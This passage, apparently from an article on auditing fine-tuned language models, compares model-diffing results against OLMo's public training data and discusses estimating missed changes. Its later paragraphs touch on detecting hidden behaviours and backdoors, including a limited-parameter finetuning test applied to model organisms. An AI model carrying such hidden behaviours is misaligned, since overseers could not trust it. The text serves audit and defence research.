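OLMo's fine-tuning data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check whether the subjects they found appeared there. They sampled 3,000 examples from each of two training stages and had GPT-4o mini label their subjects. The table gives the share of examples in each stage and the number of matching directions.

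| Subject | First stage | Second stage | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 0.10% | 0.13% | 3 |
| Chinese ideology | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Poetry | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
| Mathematics | 4.84% | 7.74% | 15 |

The check confirms that OLMo trained on Midjourney prompts, which would have been hard to guess. But it is based on three or four examples in each sample. Chinese ideology was just as common but produced no direction, and neither did political content, which made up between 1.74% and 3.74% of the data. The amount of data on a subject is therefore a poor predictor of whether the method will find a direction for it.

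Zhong and Raghunathan argue that training on data about a subject need not change a model's behaviour. OLMo trained on plenty of mathematics but solved only 8.5% of the problems in a standard school-level test, compared with 80.6% for Llama 3 8B. Their explanation is plausible, but the same mismatch between the training data and the method's findings would appear if training on politics had changed OLMo and the method had missed it. Inspecting the training data cannot settle which happened, because the data only show what could have changed the model.

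Someone could separate them by retraining OLMo without the political examples and comparing the two models. The comparison would show whether those examples had any effect, although the second model would not be a matched control because its prompts would differ.

### Auditing without a list of true changes

Without a complete list of what changed, an auditor can measure how many of a method's findings are correct but not how many changes it missed. For example, the two methods that compare answers found that a newer version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables. A count confirmed that tables had gone from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%, but no similar count can show that nothing else changed.

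A confirmed difference is still useful, since nobody had documented this one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends treating such comparisons as a first step that can suggest "unknown unknowns", followed by rigorous tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* offers one such test, but the auditor must already have a particular behaviour in mind, such as one suggested by a comparison. The test fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters to draw out the suspected behaviour, which becomes more noticeable in models that already have it than in models that do not. The paper applies the test to both released models and model organisms.

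Comparing the results of two methods that work in different ways can give a rough estimate of how many changes both missed. Suppose one method finds 20 confirmed changes, the other finds 15, and five of these are found by both. The second method found a quarter of the first one's changes. If it also found a quarter of all changes, there are about 60 in total. The two methods together found 30, so they missed about 30. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous changes are easy for both methods to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

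Another approach is to add known behaviours to a developer's real training data and count how many the method recovers. This keeps the varied background that makes released models hard to audit, while providing some known answers to check the method against. The recovery rate would apply only to behaviours similar to the added ones, so a method that finds nine out of ten verbal habits might still miss most backdoors.
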